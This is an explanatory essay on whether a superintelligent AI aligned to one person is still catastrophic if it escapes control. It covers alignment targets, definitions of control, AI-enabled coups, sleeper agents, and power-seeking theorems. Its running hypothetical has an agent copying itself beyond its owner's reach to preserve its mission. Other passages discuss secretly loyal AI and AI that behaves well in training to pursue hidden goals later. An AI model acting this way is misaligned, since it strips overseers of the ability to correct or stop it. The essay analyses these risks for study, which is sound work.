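# Would a powerful AI that serves one person's wishes still be a catastrophic risk if it escaped human control?

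## What it means for an AI to serve one person and to escape control

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Much of the field grew out of worry about misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its designers or users intended. A sufficiently capable misaligned system might disempower people in pursuit of something nobody asked for. If designers succeed in making a system that does what one person wants, such as its owner or the head of a company or government, that worry no longer applies. But the system still doesn't serve everyone else's wishes, and the person it serves might lose the ability to correct it or switch it off.

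These questions matter most for AI far more capable than people. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider AI that surpasses humans in all or virtually all cognitive capacities, and they assume it is an agent, meaning it pursues goals autonomously. The catastrophes they consider include human extinction, the permanent loss of humanity's say over its future, and the subjugation of most people by a few who command the AI.

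In a hypothetical case, a founder gives a very capable agent a single instruction, to make the company the leader in its market and keep it there. The agent works out that the company's lead depends on the agent continuing to run. A power cut, a court order, a rival's hackers or a founder who has doubts could interrupt it, so it copies itself to machines that neither the founder nor anyone else can reach. The founder never asked for the copies, but the agent makes them to carry out the instruction, not to further an ambition of its own.

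The words "and keep it there" turn the instruction into an open-ended goal, one with no limit in time or amount, so the agent can always use more resources to further it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung illustrate the difference with "maximize pleasure", which is open-ended, and "have fun tonight", which is limited to one night. The agent's reasoning about its own survival is an example of instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means, such as resources, power and its own survival.

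### Alignment with whom

Whether an AI is aligned depends on whose wishes it is supposed to follow. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this person or group the alignment target, and they treat alignment as a correspondence between the AI's goals and the target's. The target could be the designers, the users, all of humanity or a single human being. Everyone else is an outsider. If the target includes every being whose interests count morally, no outsider has a moral claim that the AI could neglect. If the target is only a company's founder, almost all of humanity is outside it, and the same AI may be closely aligned with the founder but badly misaligned with the founder's competitors, employees and customers. Alignment also comes in degrees, so an AI can follow its target's wishes in most matters and depart from them in a few.

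A user-aligned AI tries to do what one particular person wants, and gives other people's interests only the weight that person gives them. If the founder cares about the company's staff, for example, the agent will take their interests into account, but only as much as the founder does.

This is a narrow kind of alignment, and it derives from a definition that the researcher Paul Christiano set out in 2018. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano called the property intent alignment, meaning that the AI is trying to do what its users want it to do. If the founder's agent misreads a memo and orders ten thousand batteries that nobody needs, it is still intent-aligned, because it was trying to do what the founder wanted. The definition also does not require the founder's wishes to be good.

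A value-aligned AI, by contrast, pursues what is good for people in general, even where its operator wants something else. Suppose the founder tells the agent to hide a fault in the brakes of the company's cars. An intent-aligned agent would hide it, but a value-aligned agent would refuse, and might keep refusing however often the founder repeated the order.

Wishes change, and an AI can handle the change in two ways. Under static alignment, the AI's goals match the person's wishes at one time, whatever that person comes to want later. Under dynamic alignment, the AI's goals keep matching as the wishes change. Suppose that after three years the founder would rather sell the company and retire:

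- A statically aligned agent goes on fighting for market share.
- A dynamically aligned agent drops the campaign and helps with the sale.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe two routes to dynamic alignment. The AI might have a standing goal of doing whatever its target wants at any given moment, or something might reliably update its goals whenever the target's goals change. The two routes look alike while the AI runs on the company's servers. Once it has left, the second could stop working if the updates depend on an engineer editing the system, because the engineer may no longer be able to reach it.

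### Why control is a different property

Alignment concerns what an AI tries to do, which is a separate matter from whether people can control it. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a legal study of superintelligence, defines the control problem as whether humans could contain or deactivate a system more capable than themselves, and the alignment problem as whether its goals would remain consistent with human values. Usage elsewhere is looser. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives "control problem" both a narrow sense, remaining in control of a superintelligent system, and a wide one, making sure that an AI turns out well by human standards, which people also call value alignment. A claim that a company has "solved control" could therefore refer to either problem.

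Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, complains that people often confuse control with alignment. Aguirre's essay *Control Inversion* breaks "meaningful human control" into five components. Applied to the founder's agent, they come to roughly this:

- **Comprehensibility:** the founder can find out what the agent is doing and why.
- **Goal modification:** the founder can replace market leadership with some other aim.
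- **Behavioral boundaries:** the founder can rule out certain acts, such as bribing officials or copying itself, and the agent stays within those limits.
- **Decision override:** the founder can reverse a single decision, such as a bid for a rival firm, while the rest of the work continues.
- **Emergency shutdown:** the founder can turn the whole thing off.

None of the five depends on whether the agent shares the founder's goals. An agent that shares them completely could fail all five because it works too fast to follow and its copies are out of reach, while a badly misaligned program could pass all five if it runs on one machine that anybody can unplug.

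Instructing an AI is also different from controlling it, though the two are hard to tell apart day to day. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines instruction as the human ability to convey to an AI what it should do, and control as the ability to keep or regain hold of a situation when the normal means of understanding and instructing the system have failed. The simplest means of control is unplugging the system, which can override anything conveyed by other means. The founder might send the agent instructions for years and see it carry out every one. That record would be evidence that instruction works, but it would be little evidence of control, which is tested only when the agent receives an order it has some reason not to follow.

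Having an off switch is not enough either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that if safety depends on people intervening, they must know enough to notice that something is wrong, have time to act, and be able in practice to halt or limit the system. An organization may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterward. If the founder's agent comes to run the payroll, the warehouses and the customers' accounts, the founder may never dare to shut it down, even with a working switch.

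Control is also possible if the AI permits it. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. As *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out, a corrigible superintelligent agent would accept constraints it could overcome. The founder's control over such an agent would be real while it lasted, but it would depend on the agent's dispositions rather than on external restraints.

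### Misuse, loss of control and escape

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI. If the founder orders the agent to wreck a competitor's hospital equipment, that is misuse, and a better-aligned agent carries out the order more faithfully.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI. Many writers reserve the term for more extreme cases. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in the opening essay of a series on the alignment problem, uses it only for scenarios in which rogue AIs become the most powerful actors in the world and people are either dead or have no say. For Carlsmith, an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, such as resisting shutdown or breaking out of its operating environment. The founder's agent fits that description if its designers didn't intend the copying either.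 It counts as rogue even though it was pursuing the founder's own goal, because Carlsmith's test is whether anybody intended the behavior, and the founder intended only the result.

Finally, an AI escapes when nobody, including its user, can correct or stop it any longer. An escape need not be a takeover. If copies of the founder's agent run on a few rented machines and write advertising, and nobody can stop them, they have escaped without dominating anybody. Whether that leads to catastrophe is a separate question. The definition applies however the escape came about. Carlsmith does not count voluntary transfers of power to AI as losses of control, but here, if the founder freely hands over the last password and nobody can take it back, the agent has still escaped.

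An AI that only one person can control has not escaped, though the two situations are easy to confuse. Suppose the founder moves the agent to a private data center, locks out the engineers and ignores the regulators. The engineers and regulators can no longer correct the agent, but it is under the founder's sole control because the founder can still stop it with a word.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason for the distinction, which is that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, the engineers and regulators have lost some control while the founder has kept it. After a real escape, the company still leads its market, so the founder is still getting the goal set at the start. But the paper also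 requires that whoever is in control can reset goals, and the founder no longer can, though a founder who never has second thoughts might take a long time to notice.

### The case in question

Alignment with the user and the possibility of correction can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations.

| | Somebody can correct or stop it | Nobody can correct or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **User-aligned** | The agent does what the founder wants, and the founder, or a wider circle of people, can halt it. The founder may still misuse it. | **The case in question.** The agent pursues what the founder wanted, and neither the founder nor anyone else can halt it. |
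| **Misaligned** | The agent pursues something its user and designers did not intend, and people can retrain it or switch it off. | The agent pursues something its user and designers did not intend, and nobody can halt it. |

Most discussion of AI loss of control concerns the bottom right cell. Chin and colleagues surveyed this discussion and report that it typically deals with takeovers by AI that is both sufficiently capable and misaligned. The top right cell has had less attention. The top left cell covers quite different situations, including an agent that a company's board, a court and its developer can all stop, and an agent that answers to the founder alone.

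An earlier paper, *Separating the “control problem” from the “alignment problem”*, combines the two properties in an example about racing drivers. Loss of control corresponds to a race whose organizers have neglected to install any protection. One driver wants to win but also to avoid significant harm to bystanders and buildings, while another is willing to risk that harm to win. The example works well for value alignment because the good driver cares about the bystanders. To represent an AI that serves one person, the driver would have to care about the bystanders exactly as much as the car's owner does, and the bystanders have no way of knowing how much that is.

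A user-aligned AI could be past stopping in at least three ways, even though one would expect it to stop when the founder wants it to. Its alignment may be static, so that it holds to the founder's original wish and treats a later order to stop as an obstacle. The order may fail to reach every copy. Or the AI may judge that the order goes against the founder's own deeper wishes, and carry on for the founder's sake. One could fairly object that an AI that ignores its user was never fully aligned with that user. People disagree about how dangerous this case is in good part because they disagree about how strong that objection is, which depends on the kind of alignment people manage to build.

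That disagreement has produced three main answers. The first is that serving a single person can be as dangerous as misalignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that anyone who accepts that a misaligned AI could disempower humanity should also accept that the people who control an aligned one could use it to disempower everyone else. Aguirre defends a second answer, that capability decides the outcome regardless of intent, because a superintelligent system would absorb power and the first people to build it would not keep control for long. The third is that obedience to a user is itself a safeguard, because an AI that follows instructions can also follow the instruction to stop. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* lists as one advantage of such an AI that its makers would not have to get everything right on the first real try.

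## The view that an AI serving one person is as dangerous as a misaligned one

The first answer takes the standard argument about misaligned AI and changes one thing in it, namely whose goals the AI pursues. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the result the alignment dilemma. If people build a misaligned AI that far surpasses them, it may take over. If they build an aligned one, the people it serves may use it to take over. For an AI that serves a single person, the second half of the dilemma goes roughly like this:

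1. A misaligned AI that surpasses people in every cognitive task could overpower humanity if it wanted to.
2. That power comes from the AI's abilities, which don't depend on whose goals it has, so an equally capable user-aligned AI could do the same.
3. A user-aligned AI tries to do what its user wants, whatever that may be.
4. A user who wanted to dominate everyone else could therefore have the AI do it.
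5. The AI gives outsiders no more weight than the user gives them. If the user gives them none, nothing in the AI's goals limits how badly they fare.

Drawing on earlier philosophical work, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that the AI's power distinguishes this case from other kinds of unequal access to technology. The owner of the only combine harvester in a valley can't use it to subdue the other residents, but this AI is assumed to be powerful enough to subdue everyone.

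*By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy* relies on the same symmetry. The essay claims that an aligned artificial superintelligence (ASI) could defeat any opposition, including a government's army. For support, it points to existing arguments that a misaligned ASI could defeat humanity, because those arguments depend on the system's capabilities rather than its goals.

The symmetry covers power but not motive. In the usual argument, a misaligned AI seeks power because power is useful for almost any goal, and some philosophers doubt this. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss an objection by Sharadin, who argues that extreme amounts of power don't generally serve a goal better than moderate amounts, and that trying to disempower humanity has costs as well as benefits. They reply that for a sufficiently superior AI the costs would be low. But a person can also supply the motive directly,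 by ordering the AI to take power. Somebody who thinks Sharadin is right about machines could still worry about the second half of the dilemma, since people do sometimes want to rule others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that many humans would take control of humanity if they could do so securely. (A user's harmless wishes might lead to power-seeking too, which is a separate argument.)

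### Where the argument gives way

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't accept the dilemma in its strict form. If the alignment target includes every being whose interests count morally, the danger no longer follows from the meaning of "alignment" alone. This is good news for alignment in general, but it doesn't help the founder's competitors in the earlier example, because the target of the founder's agent includes only the founder. It also leaves open who chooses the target. Developers who know how to build an AI for all of humanity could probably use much the same methods to build one for themselves.

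The founder's kindness would protect outsiders to some extent, but if the founder stopped caring about them, a dynamically aligned agent would too.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that because alignment comes in degrees, partial alignment could either reduce the danger or add to it. An AI might be aligned well enough not to seize power for itself, but not well enough for anyone to direct it through a long conspiracy. Or it might still threaten to take over while also being obedient enough to commit a single catastrophic act when someone asks. They make a similar point about static alignment, in which the AI's goals stay fixed while the person's change. A person who plans to seize a country needs an AI that keeps taking instructions through every change and setback, and a statically aligned AI would stop doing so. Once the founder's agent has escaped, the founder may no longer be able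 to direct it against new enemies, although it could still do damage by carrying out an order given before the escape.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore conclude that, other things being equal, better alignment makes an AI takeover less likely and catastrophic misuse more likely, though the tradeoff depends on circumstances. That is weaker than the claim that an AI serving one person is as dangerous as a misaligned one. The symmetry shows that both kinds of AI could cause a catastrophe. Whether they are equally dangerous depends on how easily a person could seize power with an AI that serves them, how likely someone is to try, and how bad the result would be compared with an AI takeover.

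### How one person could seize power without other people's help

One reason for doubt is that no dictator has ever ruled alone. Dictators need soldiers to fire, clerks to collect taxes, and enough of the population to keep working. Any of these people can refuse, which limits what a ruler can order.

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this limit. The report concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It argues that leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that established democracies are also at risk. It describes three things that would make such a coup easier.

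The most straightforward risk is AI that is openly loyal to one person. If a head of state replaces soldiers and officials with machines that put the head of state's orders first, fewer people could refuse those orders. This is most worrying in the military, where competition between countries may lead them to deploy autonomous weapons before anyone has built adequate safeguards. The report argues that loyal AI in the civil service would also help a ruler take power, because it could carry out surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents. Strikes would lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs, and the ruler could eventually replace even the supporters who had helped with the coup.

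An AI could also be secretly loyal, appearing to serve the law or its ordinary users while advancing someone else's interests. The head of an AI company could direct an AI workforce to build this loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would then build it into their successors, until a military adopted one of them. That system would be closely aligned, but with a person most of its users had never thought about. Researchers have already built small "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they get the chance to act on it. These models show that hidden goals are possible in principle, but not that anyone could carry a secret loyalty through several generations of systems and past a military's tests.

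The remaining factor is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might be the only people who can use the most capable systems, perhaps for security reasons. They could have millions of copies of these systems designing weapons, finding loopholes in a constitution or hacking the state's existing military robots. They might not need to control an entire army. Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

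The report illustrates this with a fictional Dr. Reeves, who runs a centralized American AI project in the 2030s. Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, then has those systems hide a loyalty to him in everything they build, and outside testers can't find it. When the president threatens to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House. Reeves starts out afraid of what the Pentagon might do with the technology, with no plan to become a dictator, and his AI adviser offers a solution.

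*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own systems internally, likewise says that a small group could use AI to carry out a coup that would once have needed many conspirators. An insider or outside attacker who got hold of the system could do the same. The primer adds that power could also change hands unintentionally if governments come to depend on advanced AI for critical operations.

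Nobody has carried out such a coup yet, so this argument rests on what AI may become able to do. But it weakens the objection from history, since the people who could once have refused might no longer be necessary. It also links the coup to loss of control. According to a reply in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a plotter has to trust the AI to seize power and can't easily use humans to monitor it, because most humans would oppose the plan. A plotter who has replaced the army, the civil service and the engineers with AI has nobody left to help if the AI turns out to be less loyal than it seemed.

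### What happens if many people have an obedient AI

A successful coup leaves one person in command. Obedient AI might instead spread to many people, and some people who think alignment is solvable fear that outcome more than a dictator.

Proponents of this view assume that AI will improve over months or years instead of days. The first people to own a very capable, obedient AI would then probably be unable to stop everyone else from building one. They could try to sabotage rival projects and monitor the world for new ones, but this might fail or provoke a nuclear war, and they might not dare to try. More and more people would own an obedient AI that could improve itself. Sooner or later, one of them might tell an AI to hide, build factories in secret, make itself smarter and take over. Knowing this, each of the others would have a reason to act first.

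People who make this argument often compare the situation to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off if nobody attacked. This may be too pessimistic about most owners. Treaties and inspections could reassure an owner who prefers peace and would attack only out of fear. But the more owners there are, the more likely it is that at least one expects to gain from attacking regardless, and one is enough to start a conflict.

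There is also some tension within the argument. If one AI could defeat all the others in a surprise attack, the first owner of a powerful AI could presumably have used a similar attack to stop anyone else from getting one. If that was too difficult, a later attacker might find it difficult too. The usual reply is that such an attack may be possible but bloody, so decent or cautious owners keep putting it off until someone less scrupulous goes ahead.

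As attackers' technology improves, so does everyone else's. Another laboratory's AI might find a cure for an engineered virus, and police drones might shoot down an assassin's drone. Pessimists answer that defenders would have to stop every kind of weapon, including kinds no one has invented yet, while an attacker needs only one that works. The world has lived for decades with nuclear weapons in the hands of a few states, which suggests that a handful of governments with obedient AI might also hold each other in check, at least for a while. This is much weaker evidence that a thousand companies or a million private owners would do the same. Optimists argue that the first governments to own such an AI will recognize the danger, agree on a moratorium, share the benefits widely enough for other countries to accept it, and use the time to build AI that is aligned with everyone. However, enforcing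 the moratorium could require enormous surveillance, and whoever ran it would hold much of the power that people had hoped to spread.

A simple calculation shows why the number of owners matters so much. Suppose each of *n* users has the same probability *p* of ordering a catastrophe, and they decide independently of one another. The chance that one particular user doesn't give the order is 1 − *p*. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance of at least one such order is

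1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is one in a thousand, that probability is about 10% with a hundred users, passes 50% at 693, and reaches 63% with a thousand.

| Number of users | If *p* is 1 in 1,000 | If *p* is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |

Nobody knows what *p* is, and the figures here are only examples. But single orders are worth counting because, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), one person who releases a capable agent without safeguards may be enough to cause a loss of control. The paper mentions ChaosGPT, an agent that somebody instructed to cause harm. ChaosGPT achieved nothing, but it shows that someone will give such an order when the tools are available, if only as a stunt. The paper's concern is what a far more capable agent would do if told to survive and spread.

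The formula gives only the chance that somebody issues the order, and the order may fail because the AI refuses it, the plan is bad, or other people and their AIs stop it. If each order succeeds with probability *q*, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand and nine orders in ten fail, the right-hand column of the table gives the chance of a catastrophe, which for a thousand users is 10% instead of 63%. If ninety-nine orders in a hundred fail, the risk is about 1%. Good defence therefore helps a great deal, but it reduces the risk by a fixed factor, and a hundred times as many users would cancel out a hundredfold reduction. That assumes *q* stays the same as AI spreads. It could fall because more defenders have good AI, or rise because attackers learn from one another.

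Users don't decide independently, either. A war or a financial crash might tempt many of them at once, and a single discovery could give them all access to the same terrible weapon. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a crisis, and that each user has a one in a hundred chance of giving the order during a crisis and no chance otherwise. The average user's chance of giving the order is still one in a thousand. But with a thousand users, the chance of at least one order is only about 10%, because nine times out of ten there is no crisis. When there is one, about ten users give the order, and defences that could stop a single attack might not stop ten.

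The risk grows with time. If the risk per user is the same each year, a hundred users over ten years pose roughly the same risk as a thousand users over one. This overstates the risk if the same decent people stay in charge throughout, since someone who has behaved well for nine years is more likely than a new person to behave well in the tenth. But people in charge die, sell their companies or lose elections, and their successors may be quite different.

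Restricting ownership of such an AI to fewer people reduces *n*, but it may raise both *p* and *q*. People who end up in sole command of the most powerful technology in the world may want power more than most, and nobody else would have an AI with which to resist them. A sole ruler with a 5% chance of ordering a catastrophe would be about as dangerous as fifty ordinary users with a 0.1% chance each.

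### Whether a takeover by a person would be less bad

The discussion so far treats catastrophe as a single outcome, but a world under a human dictator could be very different from one under a misaligned AI. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a research note by Davidson, argues that the human dictator may not be preferable, contrary to what most people probably assume at first.

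The note first compares ordinary people with ordinary AI. Evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty, and so does everyday life, where people can usually get away with some of both. But developers can watch an AI closely during training and reward it only when it behaves well. Davidson finds today's models more patient, honest and selfless than people generally are, and expects future AI to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

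The relevant comparison is between the sort of human who would seize power and the sort of AI that would, rather than between a random human and a random AI. Seizing power is evidence about the values of whoever does it. For an AI the evidence looks bad, since it suggests that the training failed. Forethought illustrates this with two bell curves that show how good a human's or an AI's values might turn out to be. The AI's curve has a better average but is much wider, because people know far less about what future AI will want. If only humans and AIs with bad enough values seize power, the AIs that do so will tend to have worse values than the humans.

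To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that goodness is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among humans, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 among AIs. Suppose also that any human or AI that scores below −2 will seize power when the chance arises. The humans who seize power then score about −2.4 on average, and the AIs that do so score about −3.6. The AIs that seize power are therefore worse on average than the humans who do, even though the average AI is better than the average human.

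Davidson then gives a reason to distrust this picture. Whether an AI seizes power may depend less on how good its aims are than on whether it respects other people's rights and accepts correction. An AI with excellent aims could still take over to achieve them. A takeover would then show that developers failed to make the AI accept correction, but it would be only moderate evidence that they also failed to give it good values. In the example, AIs that take over for reasons unrelated to their scores would still have an average score of 1.

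A human takeover may be evidence that the new ruler has bad values. People vary enormously in how moral they are, and someone who would grab power over the whole world is likely to have what psychologists call dark triad traits: narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others. Humans can also be sadistic or vengeful. A misaligned AI might be indifferent to people, but it would have less reason to want them to suffer. However, Forethought notes that people often behave badly because they gain something from it, and a ruler who already has everything would have less to gain. Forethought also expects AI to be more competent than a human ruler and to avoid some disastrous mistakes, although a human who took the AI's advice could avoid them too.

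Davidson calls the note rough and leans only somewhat toward thinking AI takeover would be less bad. Davidson also sees it as a serious weakness in the case that developers increasingly train AI on long tasks with automatic scoring, which rewards productivity and cleverness but not particularly kindness. An AI trained this way might use most of the future for purposes that people would find worthless.

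Readers of the forum LessWrong mostly attacked this part of the comparison in their comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. The commenter evhub thought the comparison correct only if alignment turns out to be easy, and expected the shift toward training on outcomes to make it hard. Another commenter pointed out that neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, routinely acquire goals their trainers never wanted. A third argued that a clever enough AI would behave well during training whatever its goals, to get the chance to pursue them later, so its good behavior would not be evidence of its values. If that is right, the good behavior of current chatbots is no evidence about a future superintelligence, and the comparison loses its initial premise. Whether training fails so completely is an empirical question, and Davidson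 replied that developers might work up gradually, using what they can verify at human level to check the systems that come next.

The other main objection was that almost no competent human wants everybody dead, whereas a misaligned AI might have goals incompatible with human survival. A critic answered that no human has ever had as much power as an obedient AI could provide. Conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and a ruler who could replace everyone with more agreeable machines might do so. The reply was that once people have enough to eat, most of what they want involves other people, so even a tyrant who wants everyone to cower needs them alive. Survival also leaves open the chance that people's situation will improve one day, which extinction would rule out.

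This seems to be the strongest point in favor of a human ruler, at least for anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than oppression. It is weaker for people who think some suffering is worse than death, as a few commenters did. One of them also observed that readers were taking "might be worse" to mean "is worse on average", and said the note's arguments supported the opposite conclusion, though with much uncertainty.

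The selection effect applies to a person who *ordered* a takeover. The founder who asked only for market leadership never decided to rule anyone. If the founder's agent seized power to achieve that, the seizure would be evidence about the agent and the wording of the instruction, but would be little evidence about the founder's character. A user-aligned AI that escapes might therefore serve a fairly ordinary person's wishes, which is better than serving a sadist's but not necessarily good.

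*AI-enabled coups* argues that preventing coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people work on preventing them. One reader objected that a human takeover might prevent an AI takeover by ending the race to build more powerful systems. The reader drew the strange conclusion that, if so, anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover above 10% should welcome a coup, because it would destroy a tenth of the future's value for certain but avert a greater expected loss.

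The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the coup removes all the danger from AI. If a 20% chance of AI takeover remained afterward, the expected loss would be 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1, or 28% of the future's value, and the coup would be worth having only if the original danger was greater than that. A remaining risk of 20% is plausible, because the plotter would have deployed AI quickly and with few checks, and rival countries might keep racing. In the same discussion, someone asked how to classify a case where the AIs keep the human leader as a figurehead while this is useful in international politics, and then remove the leader. For years, this would look like a human takeover to everyone but the AIs, including the leader.

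### How far people's values diverge when they have great power

If AI gives ordinary people the power to bring about the future they want, most others may find the result catastrophic, even if nobody involved is cruel. In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024), Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart argue that people who agree about what is good in today's world might want radically different things if they had much more power. Their example is a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. If the utilitarian controlled the future, he might replace humanity with systems that produce pleasure efficiently and know nothing of the real world, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each would regard the other's future as a terrible loss.

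In a passage quoted by AI Impacts, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that moral systems agree on familiar cases, such as stealing from the poor or giving to charity, because people worked them out with those cases in mind. The systems disagree more as cases become less familiar, much as two lines drawn through the same cluster of points can end up far apart at the edge of the page.

Scarcity can also bring people into conflict even when their aims are compatible. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be cubes. Both could have their way, since everything could be a red cube. But if both projects need all the available energy, they are rivals. This might never matter for a person with modest wishes, but it would matter to the founder's competitors, because the founder's open-ended wish to lead the market could use up any amount of energy,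 and so could their own wishes.

The main counterargument is that people might come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Some go further and expect absolute power to improve a ruler. On this view, past rulers were cruel mostly because they were afraid, badly informed or short of money. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow, and whose AI could supply honest advice and unlimited wealth, would have none of these reasons to be cruel. Making everyone else rich would cost almost nothing, so even a ruler who only slightly preferred other people's happiness to their misery would do it.

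History gives this limited support. Leopold II was a tolerable king to the Belgians, who had a parliament, but his private rule over the Congo was among the most brutal in colonial history. He exploited the Congolese for rubber. A ruler with a superintelligent AI would need neither rubber nor the people who gathered it, but people whom a ruler didn't need have sometimes fared worse than those whose labor the ruler exploited. Comfort also doesn't reliably make people reflect. A ruler could ask for flattery and entertainment instead, and an AI that tries to do what its user wants would provide them.

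## The view that capability decides the outcome, whatever the intent

The founder in the earlier example wishes nobody harm, and the agent is trying to do what the founder wants. Some people still expect a catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. They argue that almost any ambitious goal is easier to achieve with more money, energy and security, and that other people own most of these or stand in the way of getting them. They also argue that nobody can stay in charge of something that thinks far faster and better than they do, however friendly it is.

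### Why different goals call for the same means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early account of instrumental convergence in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using a chess-playing robot as an example. Playing chess is a harmless goal, but the robot can't win games if someone turns it off, it will win more of them with extra computing power, and it will stop trying to win if someone rewrites its goal. Unless its designers do something to prevent it, the robot therefore has reason to resist shutdown, acquire resources and protect its goal from changes.

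The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into two general theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent agent might want something that people find pointless. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same means. In a later book, Bostrom listed five: survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

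In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin quotes Bostrom's example of an agent that only wants to calculate the decimals of pi. The agent cooperates with people as long as doing so gets it more decimals. If it comes to expect more decimals from destroying the human species, its behavior "would instantly take a sinister turn". Its earlier cooperation was real, but it depended on circumstances that later changed.

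Instrumental convergence doesn't depend on where the goal came from. An agent that wants market leadership because its founder does has the same reasons to stay running and gather resources as one that acquired the goal through a fault in its training. But a founder who wants to lead a market usually also wants not to kill anybody, and a user-aligned agent takes on that wish too. The founder's decency gives the agent reasons to hold back, but it would have to cover every means a superhuman strategist could think of. The founder would certainly object to murder, but may never have considered how much of a region's electricity the company should be allowed to buy, or how many politicians it should win over with good arguments.

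### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of this argument mathematically. It uses Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a value, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible.

Suppose an agent can either shut down or keep running and then settle permanently in state A, B or C. It cares only about its long-run average reward. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four final states, counting shutdown as one. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, and in the other eighteen the agent does best by staying on. The agent doesn't value survival for its own sake, but it has to keep running to reach three of the four states that might have the highest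 reward.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* extends this kind of counting to much more complicated environments. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the central theorem for two states, *s* and *s′*. If the futures available from *s* contain a copy of the futures available from *s′*, then *s* gives the agent at least as much power on most reward functions. The terms have special meanings:

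- "Power" is roughly how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over the reward functions it might have.
- One set of futures contains a "copy" of another if relabeling the states turns the second set into part of the first.
- "Most" refers to shuffling. Take any assignment of probabilities to finitely many reward functions, and shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way. At least as many of the shuffled versions favor *s* as favor *s′*.

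A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), shows that the tendency gets stronger as these symmetries multiply. The original work proved that, in one toy environment, at least half of the shuffled versions of any reward function make it optimal to avoid a dead end. The follow-up raised that bound to three quarters. It also suggests that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal to die at once.

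The theorem has limits that matter a good deal for an AI that serves one person. It applies only to environments with certain symmetries, although Turner and colleagues point out that many environments in which an agent can be shut down have them. It also describes optimal policies, and a trained AI may behave differently. Most importantly, it counts reward functions without regard to how likely anyone is to want them. A founder's wish for the agent to stop after three good years is ordinary, even though the corresponding reward function is unusual by the theorem's count.

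Having options is also different from dominating people, and the small example has nobody to dominate. An argument from the theorem to a catastrophe has to assume that other people hold the resources the agent could use, or that they might close off its options.

### Wishes with an end and wishes without one

How much an agent gains from extra resources depends on what it is trying to do. Sharadin's example is the wish to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now. A dollar is enough, and a million dollars wouldn't make success more likely. Some goals, such as belonging to the middle class, even rule out great wealth. Gallow makes a similar point in *Instrumental Divergence* about an agent whose only goal is to fetch a customer a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to develop advanced technology or repurpose the customer's atoms would delay the milk.

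Open-ended goals are different because an agent can always use more resources to pursue them further. It would have been much safer for the founder to ask the agent to make the company the market leader by the end of next year and then stop, but a deadline and a fixed target don't remove the problem entirely. An agent that has probably succeeded can still use more resources to become more certain of success. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that even a slightly lower risk of being destroyed, or of having one's goals changed, is useful for many goals and need not require much. The deadline helps because it leaves less time for precautions to be useful.

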